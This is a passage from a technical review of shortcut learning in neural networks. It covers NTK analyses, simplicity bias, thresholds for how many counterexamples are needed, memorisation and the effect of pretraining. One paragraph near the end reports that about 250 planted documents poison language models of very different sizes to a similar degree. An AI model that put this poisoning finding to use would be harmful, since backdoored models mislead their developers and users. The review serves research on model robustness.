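A very wide network trained in small steps behaves approximately like a simpler method, kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). This kernel, $k(x, x')$, measures how much an update on example $x'$ changes the output for $x$. The network's output is a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, and the network learns those with larger eigenvalues faster.

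Hermann and colleagues analysed networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the examples in each class are nearly identical. The centre of class $+1$ is $m = (\alpha_s\mu_s, \alpha_c\mu_c)$, and the centre of class $-1$ is $-m$. They calculated how the shape of the output function changes when a slight rescaling of one pattern moves the centre from $m$ to $m'$.

A linear network's kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, $\phi(x) = m\cdot x/\lVert m\rVert^2$. The output is $\tfrac12\phi(x)\phi(m)$. Rescaling a pattern replaces $\phi(m)$ with $\phi(m')$, which only multiplies the output function by a constant, so its shape stays the same whichever pattern is rescaled.

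For ReLU they used a quadratic approximation to the kernel, which has two such eigenfunctions. One is the same linear function, and the other gives $x$ and $-x$ the same value. If the rescaling turns the centre through an angle $\theta$, the ratio of their contributions goes from 1 to

$$\frac{1+\cos^2\theta}{2\cos\theta}.$$

The output is now a different mixture, so its shape has changed. It is more sensitive to the pattern with the larger $\alpha_i\mu_i$, because shrinking that pattern turns the centre further than shrinking the other by the same percentage. For the two products to be equal, a shortcut with 85% predictivity needs only 1.24 times the amplification of a discriminative pattern with 90%, while a shortcut with 60% needs about 5 times.

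These thresholds are rough, because the assumption of little variation within classes would make both patterns almost perfectly predictive. The calculated effect is also tiny, since turning the centre by 30 degrees reduces the alignment between the old and new output functions by only about one part in 75,000. The analysis explains the direction of the bias but not why it is so large in the experiments.

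The result for linear networks is also limited, because it depends on variation within classes. Without that variation, the linear output in terms of the hidden numbers is proportional to $\alpha_s^2\mu_s z_s + \alpha_c^2\mu_c z_c$, so the amplified pattern still counts for more. The experiments had plenty of variation, and fitting it pushes a linear network's weights towards the optimal ones.

Linear networks can rely on shortcuts for another reason. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied data in which aligned examples form large clusters and counterexamples form small ones. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles to each other. A cluster with a share $\pi$ of the data and a centre $\mu$ then receives a weight of size

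$$\frac{\pi\lVert\mu\rVert}{v + \pi\lVert\mu\rVert^2},$$

where $v$ is the average variance within clusters. If $v = 0$, the size of the cluster has no effect. With $v = 1$ and centres of length 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the examples gets about 13 times the weight of one with 2.5%. This doesn't contradict the finding that linear networks are unbiased. These are the weights of the best linear fit to the training data, and Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond the optimum as bias.

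### Patterns that predict the label equally well

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made the patterns equally predictive. In one of their training sets, the colour, shape, scale and orientation of a simple object always changed together, so each gave the right label every time. The test images contained all combinations of these patterns. A network that used only colour would score 100% when the researchers graded it on colour and 33% on any other pattern, since there were three classes.

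A fully connected network, a convolutional ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, each trained ten times from different random weights, all relied overwhelmingly on colour. ResNet-20 also made some use of scale, then shape, then orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, scale took its place. On photographs of faces, all three networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, but none of these patterns alone accounted for their accuracy. The networks had probably also learned a pattern that the dataset's annotations don't cover.

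Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order to how many weight settings implement each rule. In earlier theory, the probability that random weights produce a function $f$ is at most about $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $K(f)$ is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Simple functions should therefore take up far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones, and training should be more likely to end in one of them.

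Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the researchers looked for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could memorise the labels for each pattern. To test how much of the weight space leads to each solution, they also trained a network to use one pattern, moved its weights by a random amount, and retrained it on the data in which all patterns agreed. The further the weights could move without the network switching patterns, the larger the region around that solution.

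| Pattern | Weights needed to memorise it | Rank in ResNet-20's preference | Rank by size of region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The complexity estimates match the order of preference exactly, but the region sizes reverse the order of scale and shape. The region test is also weaker evidence for the explanation than it may seem, because it retrains the network after each move and so partly measures the same gradient descent preference that the region sizes are meant to explain.

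Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that an untrained network gives some indication of which patterns it will prefer after training. They fed images that varied in colour, shape and texture through convolutional networks with random weights, then trained a linear decoder to read each property from the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

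After training on data in which two of these properties both predicted the label perfectly, the order was the same, with colour easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture. In some layers, the less decodable property was harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted every label. These tests measure encoding, meaning what someone can read from the network's internal activity, and don't directly show which property determined the output.

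### When the better pattern loses completely

In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen directly measured which pattern a network relies on. Half of each 32-bit input contained an easy pattern, which a linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard pattern, which requires XOR. The hard pattern agreed with the label in 90% of the examples. A small fully connected network, trained on 256 examples, relied on the hard pattern when the easy one had little predictive value. Once the easy pattern agreed with the label in 80% of the examples, the network relied more on it.

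*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports more extreme cases. It measures a pattern's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the pattern allows. A "linear" pattern is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one piece is enough. In a "five-slab" pattern, the classes alternate across five regions along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

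Their main dataset had one linear pattern and 49 five-slab patterns, all perfectly predictive. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used the linear pattern alone. Scrambling every slab pattern in the test data left the predictions unchanged, while scrambling the linear one reduced accuracy to chance. When the researchers removed the linear pattern from the training data, the networks learned the slab patterns and reached 100% accuracy. The networks could therefore learn the complex patterns but didn't when a simpler one was present.

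The result was the same with images. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard convolutional networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In one experiment, the linear pattern predicted the label correctly in only 95% of examples, while many seven-slab patterns did so in all of them. The networks still used only the linear pattern and scored about 95% on the test set, even after Shah and colleagues had searched for better training settings. The networks fitted between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples, so they must have memorised many of those that the linear pattern got wrong. Once they had memorised these counterexamples, they had little to gain from learning the better pattern.

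Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear pattern and one three-slab pattern. The theorem covers only a fixed number of training steps, after which the weights on the linear pattern are larger than those on the three-slab pattern by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of the input.

### Frequency shortcuts

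Some shortcuts are hard for people to notice. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad shapes and high frequencies for fine detail. A network may need only a few of these frequencies to recognise a class.

Networks that predict continuous values tend to learn low frequencies first. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) found that what classifiers learned first depended more on how distinctive a frequency band was than on how low it was. They created four datasets in which one class contained frequencies from only one band. ResNet-18 learned that class first in every dataset, even when the band was the highest.

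They then trained ResNet-18 on ten classes of photographs and kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for a given class. With the zebra frequencies alone, the network still recognised 80% of zebras, compared with 96% on full images. It also labelled 12% of the other images as zebras after the same filtering. The network labelled an unfiltered photograph of a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra, with high confidence.

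*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025), a follow-up with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, found such frequencies in both convolutional networks and transformers. Removing all but the key frequencies raised the share of window screens that ResNet-18 recognised from 66% to 94%.

The networks did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes when tested on newly collected or corrupted photographs, which keep most of their texture, but worse on those classes when tested on paintings, cartoons and toys. The transformer with the most frequency shortcuts was also 58% accurate on corrupted photographs, compared with 49% for a ResNet-50 that had similar accuracy on ordinary images. The filtering test shows that a few frequencies are enough for recognition, but a network may still use other information when it is available. All these networks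 learned from images and class labels alone, so the results may not apply to models trained on images and text.

### Transformers and fully connected networks

The three architectures in the equal-predictivity experiment gave largely similar results, but architectures can differ when patterns are noisy or complex. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks on patterns whose label is the parity of a hidden half of their bits. Random errors set the predictivity, and adding bits lowered the availability. Transformers did better than fully connected networks when predictivity was low, but worse when availability was low. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause.

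One experiment combined five weak patterns, each right 60% of the time, with a strong pattern that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both types of network fitted the training data almost perfectly but generally failed to use the strong pattern once it had ten or more bits. When the weak patterns had only two bits each, this failure began when the strong pattern had 14 bits. Shorter weak patterns may have left fewer irrelevant bits for memorising examples.

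The fully connected networks improved when given fresh examples, while the transformers often did worse. In a separate test with only two patterns, both architectures learned to use the better one in every setting when given at least 80,000 examples.

### Are "simple", "available" and "learned fast" the same?

Paren lists at least six definitions of a simple pattern, including few linear pieces, low frequency and a short description. Paren argues that these definitions probably agree in practice, because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a pattern. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work relied on partly artificial datasets because it had no general definition of a feature. Their own definition covers networks with one hidden layer.

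The experiments suggest that the three terms name different properties:

- **Simple and available.** Amplifying a pattern makes networks rely on it more, but it doesn't change the number of pieces in its decision boundary. Simplicity is one cause of availability, and size is another.
- **Learned fast and relied on.** In the analysis by Lim and colleagues, moving a cluster's centre further from the origin makes a network learn that direction faster, but it can lower the direction's weight in the final rule. In the parity experiments of Qiu and colleagues, networks learned the shortcut first and still ended up classifying counterexamples correctly.

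Availability also depends on the network and its training. In Hermann and Lampinen's artificial images, shape was more available than texture, but networks trained on ImageNet usually rely more on texture. After 10,000 training steps, Paren's transformers reached 76% test accuracy on an 18-bit pattern with 8,000 different examples, but only 50% with 80,000. With 100,000 steps, they learned the pattern perfectly from the larger set.

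Researchers can estimate availability before training, at least roughly:

| Measure | What it requires | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding from an untrained network (Hermann and Lampinen) | Labels for each pattern and a linear decoder | Gave the right order for colour, shape and texture |
| Alignment of a pattern's labels with the NTK (Lim and colleagues) | Labels for each pattern and the network's gradients | Higher for shortcut labels than for true labels in Waterbirds and CelebA |
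| Differences between the classes' average frequencies (Wang and colleagues) | Only the labelled images | Picked out zebras and hummingbirds, which the network learned early |

The NTK evidence, which comes from a pretrained ResNet-18, is less predictive than it looks. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the mistakes of trained networks, so they already knew what the networks had learned. They also found that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger pattern dominates the true labels.

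Decoding and NTK alignment can only rank patterns that someone has already thought of and labelled. Comparing frequencies doesn't require a list of candidate patterns, but it averages over position, so it could easily miss a small mark in one corner.

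## How many counterexamples does it take for the discriminative pattern to win?

How many counterexamples are needed depends largely on how easily the network can memorise them instead of learning from them. In the linear example worked out below, about 24 counterexamples are enough, whether there are a thousand aligned examples or a million. When the discriminative pattern is hard to read, the share of counterexamples matters more than their number.

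### Why a network uses a shortcut it doesn't need

If some digits are smudged, the corner mark adds information, and even the best possible classifier would use it. It is harder to explain why a network uses the mark when every digit is legible. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies this case with tasks in which a linear classifier can get every label right from the discriminative pattern alone. The spurious pattern takes only two values and, within each class, varies independently of the discriminative pattern.

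In the simplest such task, an example with label $y$ consists of two numbers. The first is the discriminative pattern and always equals $y$. The second is the shortcut, which is $By$ in aligned examples and $-By$ in counterexamples. Given enough time, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier, the one with the shortest weights that separate the classes with a margin of 1. With a weight $w_c$ on the discriminative pattern and $w_s$ on the shortcut, this requires

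$$w_c + Bw_s \ge 1 \ \text{ (aligned examples)}, \qquad w_c - Bw_s \ge 1 \ \text{ (counterexamples)}.$$

Adding the two conditions gives $w_c \ge 1$, so the shortest solution is $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$. One counterexample among a million aligned examples is enough to make this classifier ignore the shortcut. Trained networks need more than one. Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

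### Geometric skew

Real images of the same class differ from each other, so a classifier needs larger weights to fit many of them than a few. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this on MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They passed the images through a layer of random weights that was large enough for a linear classifier to separate the classes. The smallest weight norm that separated the classes grew with the number of training images, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They don't explain this growth, but suspect that larger datasets contain rarer and harder examples.

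The classifier therefore has a cheaper alternative to learning the digits properly. It can use the shortcut for the aligned images and use the rest of the image only to fit the few counterexamples. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the shortest weights that fit all the images without the shortcut, and $w_{\min}$ the shortest that fit only the counterexamples. If $\kappa = \lVert w_{\min}\rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ and the shortcut has size $B = 1$, the theorem states, in its informal version, that

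$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac1\kappa - 1.$$

With very few counterexamples, $\kappa$ is close to zero. At $\kappa = 0.01$, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the shortcut changes the output by at least 1.6, more than enough to flip a prediction that has a margin of 1. At $\kappa = 0.9$, the weight is at most 0.11. The bounds are loose between these two values of $\kappa$, and Nagarajan and colleagues did not try to tighten them.

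In the MNIST task, the maximum-margin classifier's accuracy on images with a reversed shortcut fell steadily as the shortcut's agreement with the training labels rose from 50% to 100%. A deep network was trained on CIFAR-10 images with an added line whose colour was correlated with the class. Its accuracy dropped by at least 10 percentage points when this correlation changed.

An imbalance in colour can reduce accuracy even if the colour doesn't predict the label. In another experiment, most photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a minority had a green one, regardless of the animal. When all the test photographs had the green tint, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to a less visible correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels.

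### A threshold of 24 counterexamples

The two-number task becomes more realistic if the classifier can memorise examples. Suppose each example also has its own noise vector, of squared length $R$ and at right angles to all the others. The classifier can then raise its output on one example by $h$ without changing its output on any other. This adds $h^2/R$ to the squared length of the weights, so the weights grow less per memorised example when the noise vectors are longer.

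Suppose first that the classifier memorises only the $k$ counterexamples. Let $u = Bw_s$ be the shortcut's contribution to the output on an aligned example. The discriminative pattern has to contribute the remaining $1-u$. On a counterexample, the two contributions add up to only $1 - 2u$, so the noise has to supply the missing $2u$. The total squared length of the weights is therefore

$$(1-u)^2 + \frac{u^2}{B^2} + \frac{4ku^2}{R},$$

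which is smallest at

$$u = \frac{1}{1 + 1/B^2 + 4k/R}.$$

A new counterexample has noise that the classifier has never seen, so its output is just $1-2u$. This is positive, and the classification correct, when

$$k > \frac R4\left(1 - \frac1{B^2}\right).$$

For $R = 100$ and $B = 5$, the threshold is 24:

| Counterexamples in training, $k$ | Shortcut's contribution, $u$ | Output on a new counterexample |
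|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | −0.92 |
| 10 | 0.69 | −0.39 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The classifier gets every training example right in all five rows, so the training accuracy doesn't show which pattern it relies on.

The threshold is proportional to $R$. With $R = 1{,}000$ it would be 240, and without noise it would be zero, as in the original two-number task. Making the shortcut stronger eventually has little effect, because the threshold never exceeds $R/4$.

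The total number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, because of the assumption that the classifier memorises only counterexamples. In fact, the shortest weights also memorise the aligned examples a little. With $m$ aligned examples, the exact threshold is

$$k > \frac{(1 - 1/B^2)\,mR}{(1 + 1/B^2)\,R + 4m}.$$

| Aligned examples, $m$ | Threshold for $R=100$, $B=5$ | Threshold as a share of all examples |
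|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.4 | 34% |
| 100 | 19.0 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 23.4 | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.0 | 0.0024% |

As the number of aligned examples grows, the threshold levels off at 24 counterexamples, so the percentage needed falls towards zero. A fixed rule such as "5% counterexamples are enough" would give too few in a small dataset and far more than needed in a large one.

This calculation still assumes that the discriminative pattern looks the same in every example and that training continues until it reaches the maximum-margin classifier. The noise vectors can all be at right angles to one another only if they have at least as many dimensions as there are examples.

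### The same effect with fewer weights than examples

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, proved a similar result without requiring the noise vectors to be at right angles. Their inputs contain the same two numbers, followed by $d-2$ numbers of ordinary random noise, so the noise has a squared length of about $d$. The maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the discriminative pattern, with high probability, if the number of examples $n$ is large enough and

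$$k < \frac n{10}, \qquad k \le \frac{d}{C_1\ln(3n)}, \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{\frac dk},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The middle condition resembles the threshold $R/4$, since it compares the number of counterexamples with the squared length of the noise. The total number of examples enters it only through a logarithm.

The proof uses the same trade-off between the shortcut and memorisation. Summing the counterexamples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, gives weights that raise the output on every counterexample by an amount proportional to $d$, but cause only random changes of order $\sqrt d$ on aligned examples. With enough dimensions, the classifier can therefore memorise the counterexamples without doing worse on the aligned ones.

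In their experiment, a linear classifier had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, about 100 of which were counterexamples, with $B = 10$. It reached 100% training accuracy, but on new data it got about 90% of the aligned examples right and only about 30% of the counterexamples. Small models can therefore also memorise the training examples that a shortcut gets wrong. The results were similar with a penalty on large weights, and with neural networks.

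The simple formula fails to predict this outcome. With a squared noise length of about 298, it gives a threshold of 74, so 100 counterexamples should have been enough. The mismatch may be because a thousand noise vectors can't all be at right angles in 298 dimensions, or because the classifier may still have been some way from the maximum margin after 50,000 passes through the data. Puli and colleagues' theorem would cover the run only if $C_1$ were below about 0.37. The formula helps explain why the number of counterexamples can matter, but it isn't reliable enough for planning data collection.

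### Statistical skew

Training usually stops long before it reaches the maximum margin. In the two-number task, the first step of gradient descent moves the shortcut's weight in proportion to $(2p-1)B$, where $p$ is the share of aligned examples. Later steps have to undo this movement, but by then the gradients are small.

Nagarajan and colleagues analysed this with the loss $e^{-yf(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the output. For $p = 0.95$, the shortcut's contribution settles near $\tfrac12\ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.47$, while the discriminative pattern's contribution keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of training time (step size times number of steps). With $B = 1$, the shortcut contributes 24% as much as the discriminative pattern after 1,000 units of training time, and still 11% as much after a million.

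This would cause errors on ordinary counterexamples only briefly, because the discriminative contribution soon exceeds 1.47. It could still cause errors if the shortcut is stronger in use than in training. A mark five times as intense would contribute 7.4, enough to reverse the answer after 1,000 units.

To separate the two kinds of skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training image, one with an aligned shortcut and one with a reversed one. They then duplicated the aligned copies until there were ten for every counterexample. Duplicates add nothing new to fit, so they don't change the maximum-margin classifier. Networks trained on the duplicated data were still less robust when the shortcut changed, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The share of counterexamples therefore matters even when the number of different counterexamples stays the same.

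The share of counterexamples also determines which pattern a network learns first. In the simplified model of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, the network learns the shortcut first if the shortcut's strength times $2p-1$ exceeds the strength of the discriminative pattern, where $p$ is the fraction of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, the shortcut must be more than 1.11 times as strong as the discriminative pattern. At 75%, it must be more than twice as strong, and at 50%, no shortcut is strong enough.

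### Larger networks can memorise the counterexamples

If memorisation lets a network keep its shortcut, a network with more room to memorise should do worse on counterexamples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this on CelebA and Waterbirds in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. An overparameterized model has more weights than it needs to fit its training data perfectly. For CelebA, the researchers varied the width of a ResNet-10. For Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained network. They also reweighted the loss so that each group counted equally, however few examples it had.

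| Dataset | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | more than 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | about 55% |

The small models made some mistakes on their training data, while the large ones made none. The average test error fell with model size, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

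The simulated data had 3,000 examples, 90% of them aligned. The shortcut and the discriminative pattern each took up 100 numbers, but the discriminative pattern had 100 times the noise variance. Larger models did worse on the worst group only when the data had both a clear shortcut and an imbalance. The harm disappeared when Sagawa and colleagues removed the shortcut's signal, or when they made aligned examples and counterexamples equally common.

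Reweighting is essential to this comparison. Without it, the models did poorly on the worst group at every size, because a rare group contributes little to the training loss, even for a small model. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also points out this restriction. It finds that how far a regression relies on a shortcut depends on the strength of regularization and on how much the shortcut varies independently of the discriminative pattern.

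Sagawa and colleagues explain their results by comparing what each strategy has to memorise. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise the counterexamples. A model that uses a noisy discriminative pattern has to memorise every example in which that pattern is unclear, including many aligned ones. If $R$ is again the squared length of an example's noise, the shortest weights for the two strategies satisfy

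$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \gamma_2\frac{k}{R}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{discriminative}}\rVert^2 \ge \gamma_3\frac{n}{R},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and the $\gamma$'s are constants. For large datasets, the comparison depends on $k/n$, which is the share of counterexamples and not their number.

Their theorem covers an extreme case, with at least 100 counterexamples, at least 2,000 aligned examples per counterexample, and at least $360{,}000\,R$ aligned examples in total. A sufficiently large model then gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. A model with no noise to memorise gets less than a quarter of its worst group wrong when data are plentiful. A hundred counterexamples are not enough here because the discriminative pattern is noisy and the shortcut has almost no noise. In the earlier calculation, the discriminative pattern was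 always clear, so one counterexample would have been enough with $R = 1$.

If the share of counterexamples matters, discarding aligned examples should help, although it adds no counterexamples. Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the CelebA training data, so that all groups were the same size. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the data had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. Discarding data would also help in the earlier calculation, where a classifier trained with 10 counterexamples gets new counterexamples right if there are no more than 18 aligned examples.

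### A handful of marked examples can teach a shortcut

So far, every aligned example has contained the shortcut, but a mark can also appear on only a few images, all of one class. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how rare a mark can be before a network stops learning it. They added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class in MNIST, Fashion (a dataset of clothing images) or CIFAR-10, which have 50,000 to 60,000 training images each. They then added it to test images and counted how often the probability of the marked class rose by more than 10 percentage points.

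The strongest pattern consisted of random pixel values spread over the whole image. With this pattern, this count rose significantly between zero and three marked training images in all three datasets and for both classes tested. Small patterns in one place had a weaker effect. On CIFAR-10, the networks learned the patterns even though training randomly shifted the images.

Across all the networks, accuracy on unmarked images stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on marked images of other classes began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training images. An ordinary test on unmarked images would therefore miss the problem.

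The experiment with natural photographs used NICO++, a dataset that labels both the object and its setting, such as grass or autumn. Yang and colleagues removed every training image with one setting, then put back a few from a single class. In five of nine trials, ten such images, less than 0.02% of the training data, made the network misclassify significantly more of the other objects in that setting as that class. Pretraining the network on ImageNet did not prevent this.

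These numbers are not directly comparable to the much larger counts in the rest of this section. A few marked images are enough to produce a measurable link between the mark and the class, while the earlier thresholds concern which of two patterns determines the network's answer. More importantly, the training data contained no counterexamples to the mark. The thousands of unmarked images aren't counterexamples, because the rule "if there is a mark, choose this class" applies only to marked images.

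Yang and colleagues' theoretical model, a linear regression, makes this precise. Let the discriminative pattern have the value $+a$ or $-a$, depending on the class, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A few examples of class $+1$ also have a mark, and all other examples have exactly zero in its place. Solving the regression shows that adding the mark to an input raises the output by about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{a^2 + \sigma^2}$$

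when the mark is rare. This doesn't depend on how rare it is. For $a = 1$ and $\sigma = \tfrac13$, the increase is 0.1 whether one example in a thousand has the mark or one in a million. Without the mark, the outputs for class $+1$ fall short of 1 by 0.1 on average, because the discriminative pattern is noisy. The mark's weight affects only marked examples, so the regression can use it to close their gap at no cost elsewhere. The effect vanishes only when there are no marked examples at all, or when $\sigma = 0$. Natural variation in the place where the mark appears makes the jump less sudden.

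Counterexamples are just as powerful in this model. If $j_+$ marked examples belong to class $+1$ and $j_-$ to the other class, the increase is multiplied by $(j_+ - j_-)/(j_+ + j_-)$. With three marked examples in class $+1$, one counterexample halves the effect and three remove it. A handful of counterexamples can therefore correct a rare shortcut once someone knows about it, but few developers would think to look for a pattern on three images out of 60,000.

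The number of examples matters in a similar way for language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 planted documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Clean text probably does little to weaken a planted pattern because it rarely contains that pattern.

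Networks with more weights more easily learn the common shortcuts that Sagawa and colleagues studied, but Yang and colleagues found that network size had no consistent effect on learning rare shortcuts. Even a small network has enough capacity to learn a mark that never contradicts its other evidence.

### How easy the patterns are to extract

The calculations above treat the discriminative pattern as a number that the classifier can read directly. A real network has to extract the pattern, and the harder that is, the more counterexamples it needs. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured this relation in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They estimated how hard a pattern is to extract by its minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the pattern's labels to someone who already has the network's representation of the inputs. The description is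 short when the network learns to detect the pattern quickly and accurately.

Their first experiment used 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the number 2, which initially always occurred together with the discriminative pattern. The researchers then replaced between 0% and 50% of the data with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but not the discriminative pattern.

| Discriminative pattern | Description length (thousands of bits) |
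|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 176 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 |

The shortcut's description length was about 0.4. When the discriminative pattern was the presence of a 1, which is as easy to detect as a 2, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples were counterexamples. When the discriminative pattern was that the first and last numbers were equal, the network failed even when a large part of the training data were counterexamples.

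The second experiment tested whether pretrained language models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one task, the discriminative pattern was agreement between subject and verb, and the shortcut was a singular noun before the verb. There were 20 such pairs of patterns, with 2,000 training sentences each. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples in the training data at which the model solved the task almost perfectly. This share was smaller when the discriminative pattern was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the discriminative pattern was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models often needed no counterexamples.

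These are correlations across pairs of patterns, and Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown a causal link. A test would be to make a pattern easier to extract and then check whether the model needs fewer counterexamples. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), reports a similar preference when models learn from rewards, so the relation may extend to other kinds of training.

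### How pretraining lowers the count

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion. They then trained each model to classify sentences, using data in which a grammatical pattern and a superficial shortcut both predicted the label. For example, every sentence in one class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the".

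The researchers paired each of four grammatical patterns with each of five superficial ones, making 20 tasks. In some runs, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the roughly 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples, in which only the grammatical pattern matched the label. They tested the models on sentences built from different templates, so that memorised phrases would not help.

| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples at which the grammatical pattern began to win |
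|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was incomplete even at 100 |
| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already partway through the switch at 0 |

The table combines all 20 tasks, but results varied widely between patterns. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but had a strong tendency to use capitalisation rather than grammar. In the task that set irregular past-tense verbs against capitalisation, RoBERTa-base switched to the verb pattern after 10 counterexamples, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

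Most of the models with little pretraining learned the grammatical patterns well when no shortcut was available, so they could already detect them. However, they did not yet rely on these patterns when a superficial one also worked. The models needed much more pretraining text to rely on grammatical patterns than to recognise them. The comparison with RoBERTa-base is not perfectly controlled, because that model was also pretrained on a wider range of sources.

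More recent results suggest that architecture also matters and can make up for some of the missing text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) applied the same tasks to models from a competition that limits pretraining to roughly as much language as a child encounters. Most relied more on superficial patterns than on grammar. A few, including ELC-BERT, clearly relied more on grammar on some tasks, sometimes to a greater degree than the much larger Llama 2.

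Pretraining has a similar effect on image networks if it covers the relevant pattern. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats in photographs where the animal's colour correlated with the label. A network trained from random weights relied on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. ImageNet contains many labelled dogs and cats, so pretraining had in effect already provided counterexamples.

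Language models can also learn new shortcuts after pretraining. Tülu 3 tends to write "I hope it is correct" in answers to mathematics questions, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced this to a subset of the model's fine-tuning data. The model never produced the phrase when the researchers removed it from all of these examples, and when they mixed examples with and without it, the rate depended on the mixture. There was no sharp threshold, because the model had learned the phrase's probability rather than a yes-or-no rule.

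The share of misleading data doesn't fully predict how well a model performs, however. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on mathematics, instruction-following and question-answering tasks, with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the data. The models often did worse at 90%, but not always, and no method was best on every task.

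### When more data of the same mix helps

More data always weakens the chance correlations of irrelevant patterns. For a shortcut, it depends on what limits the network.

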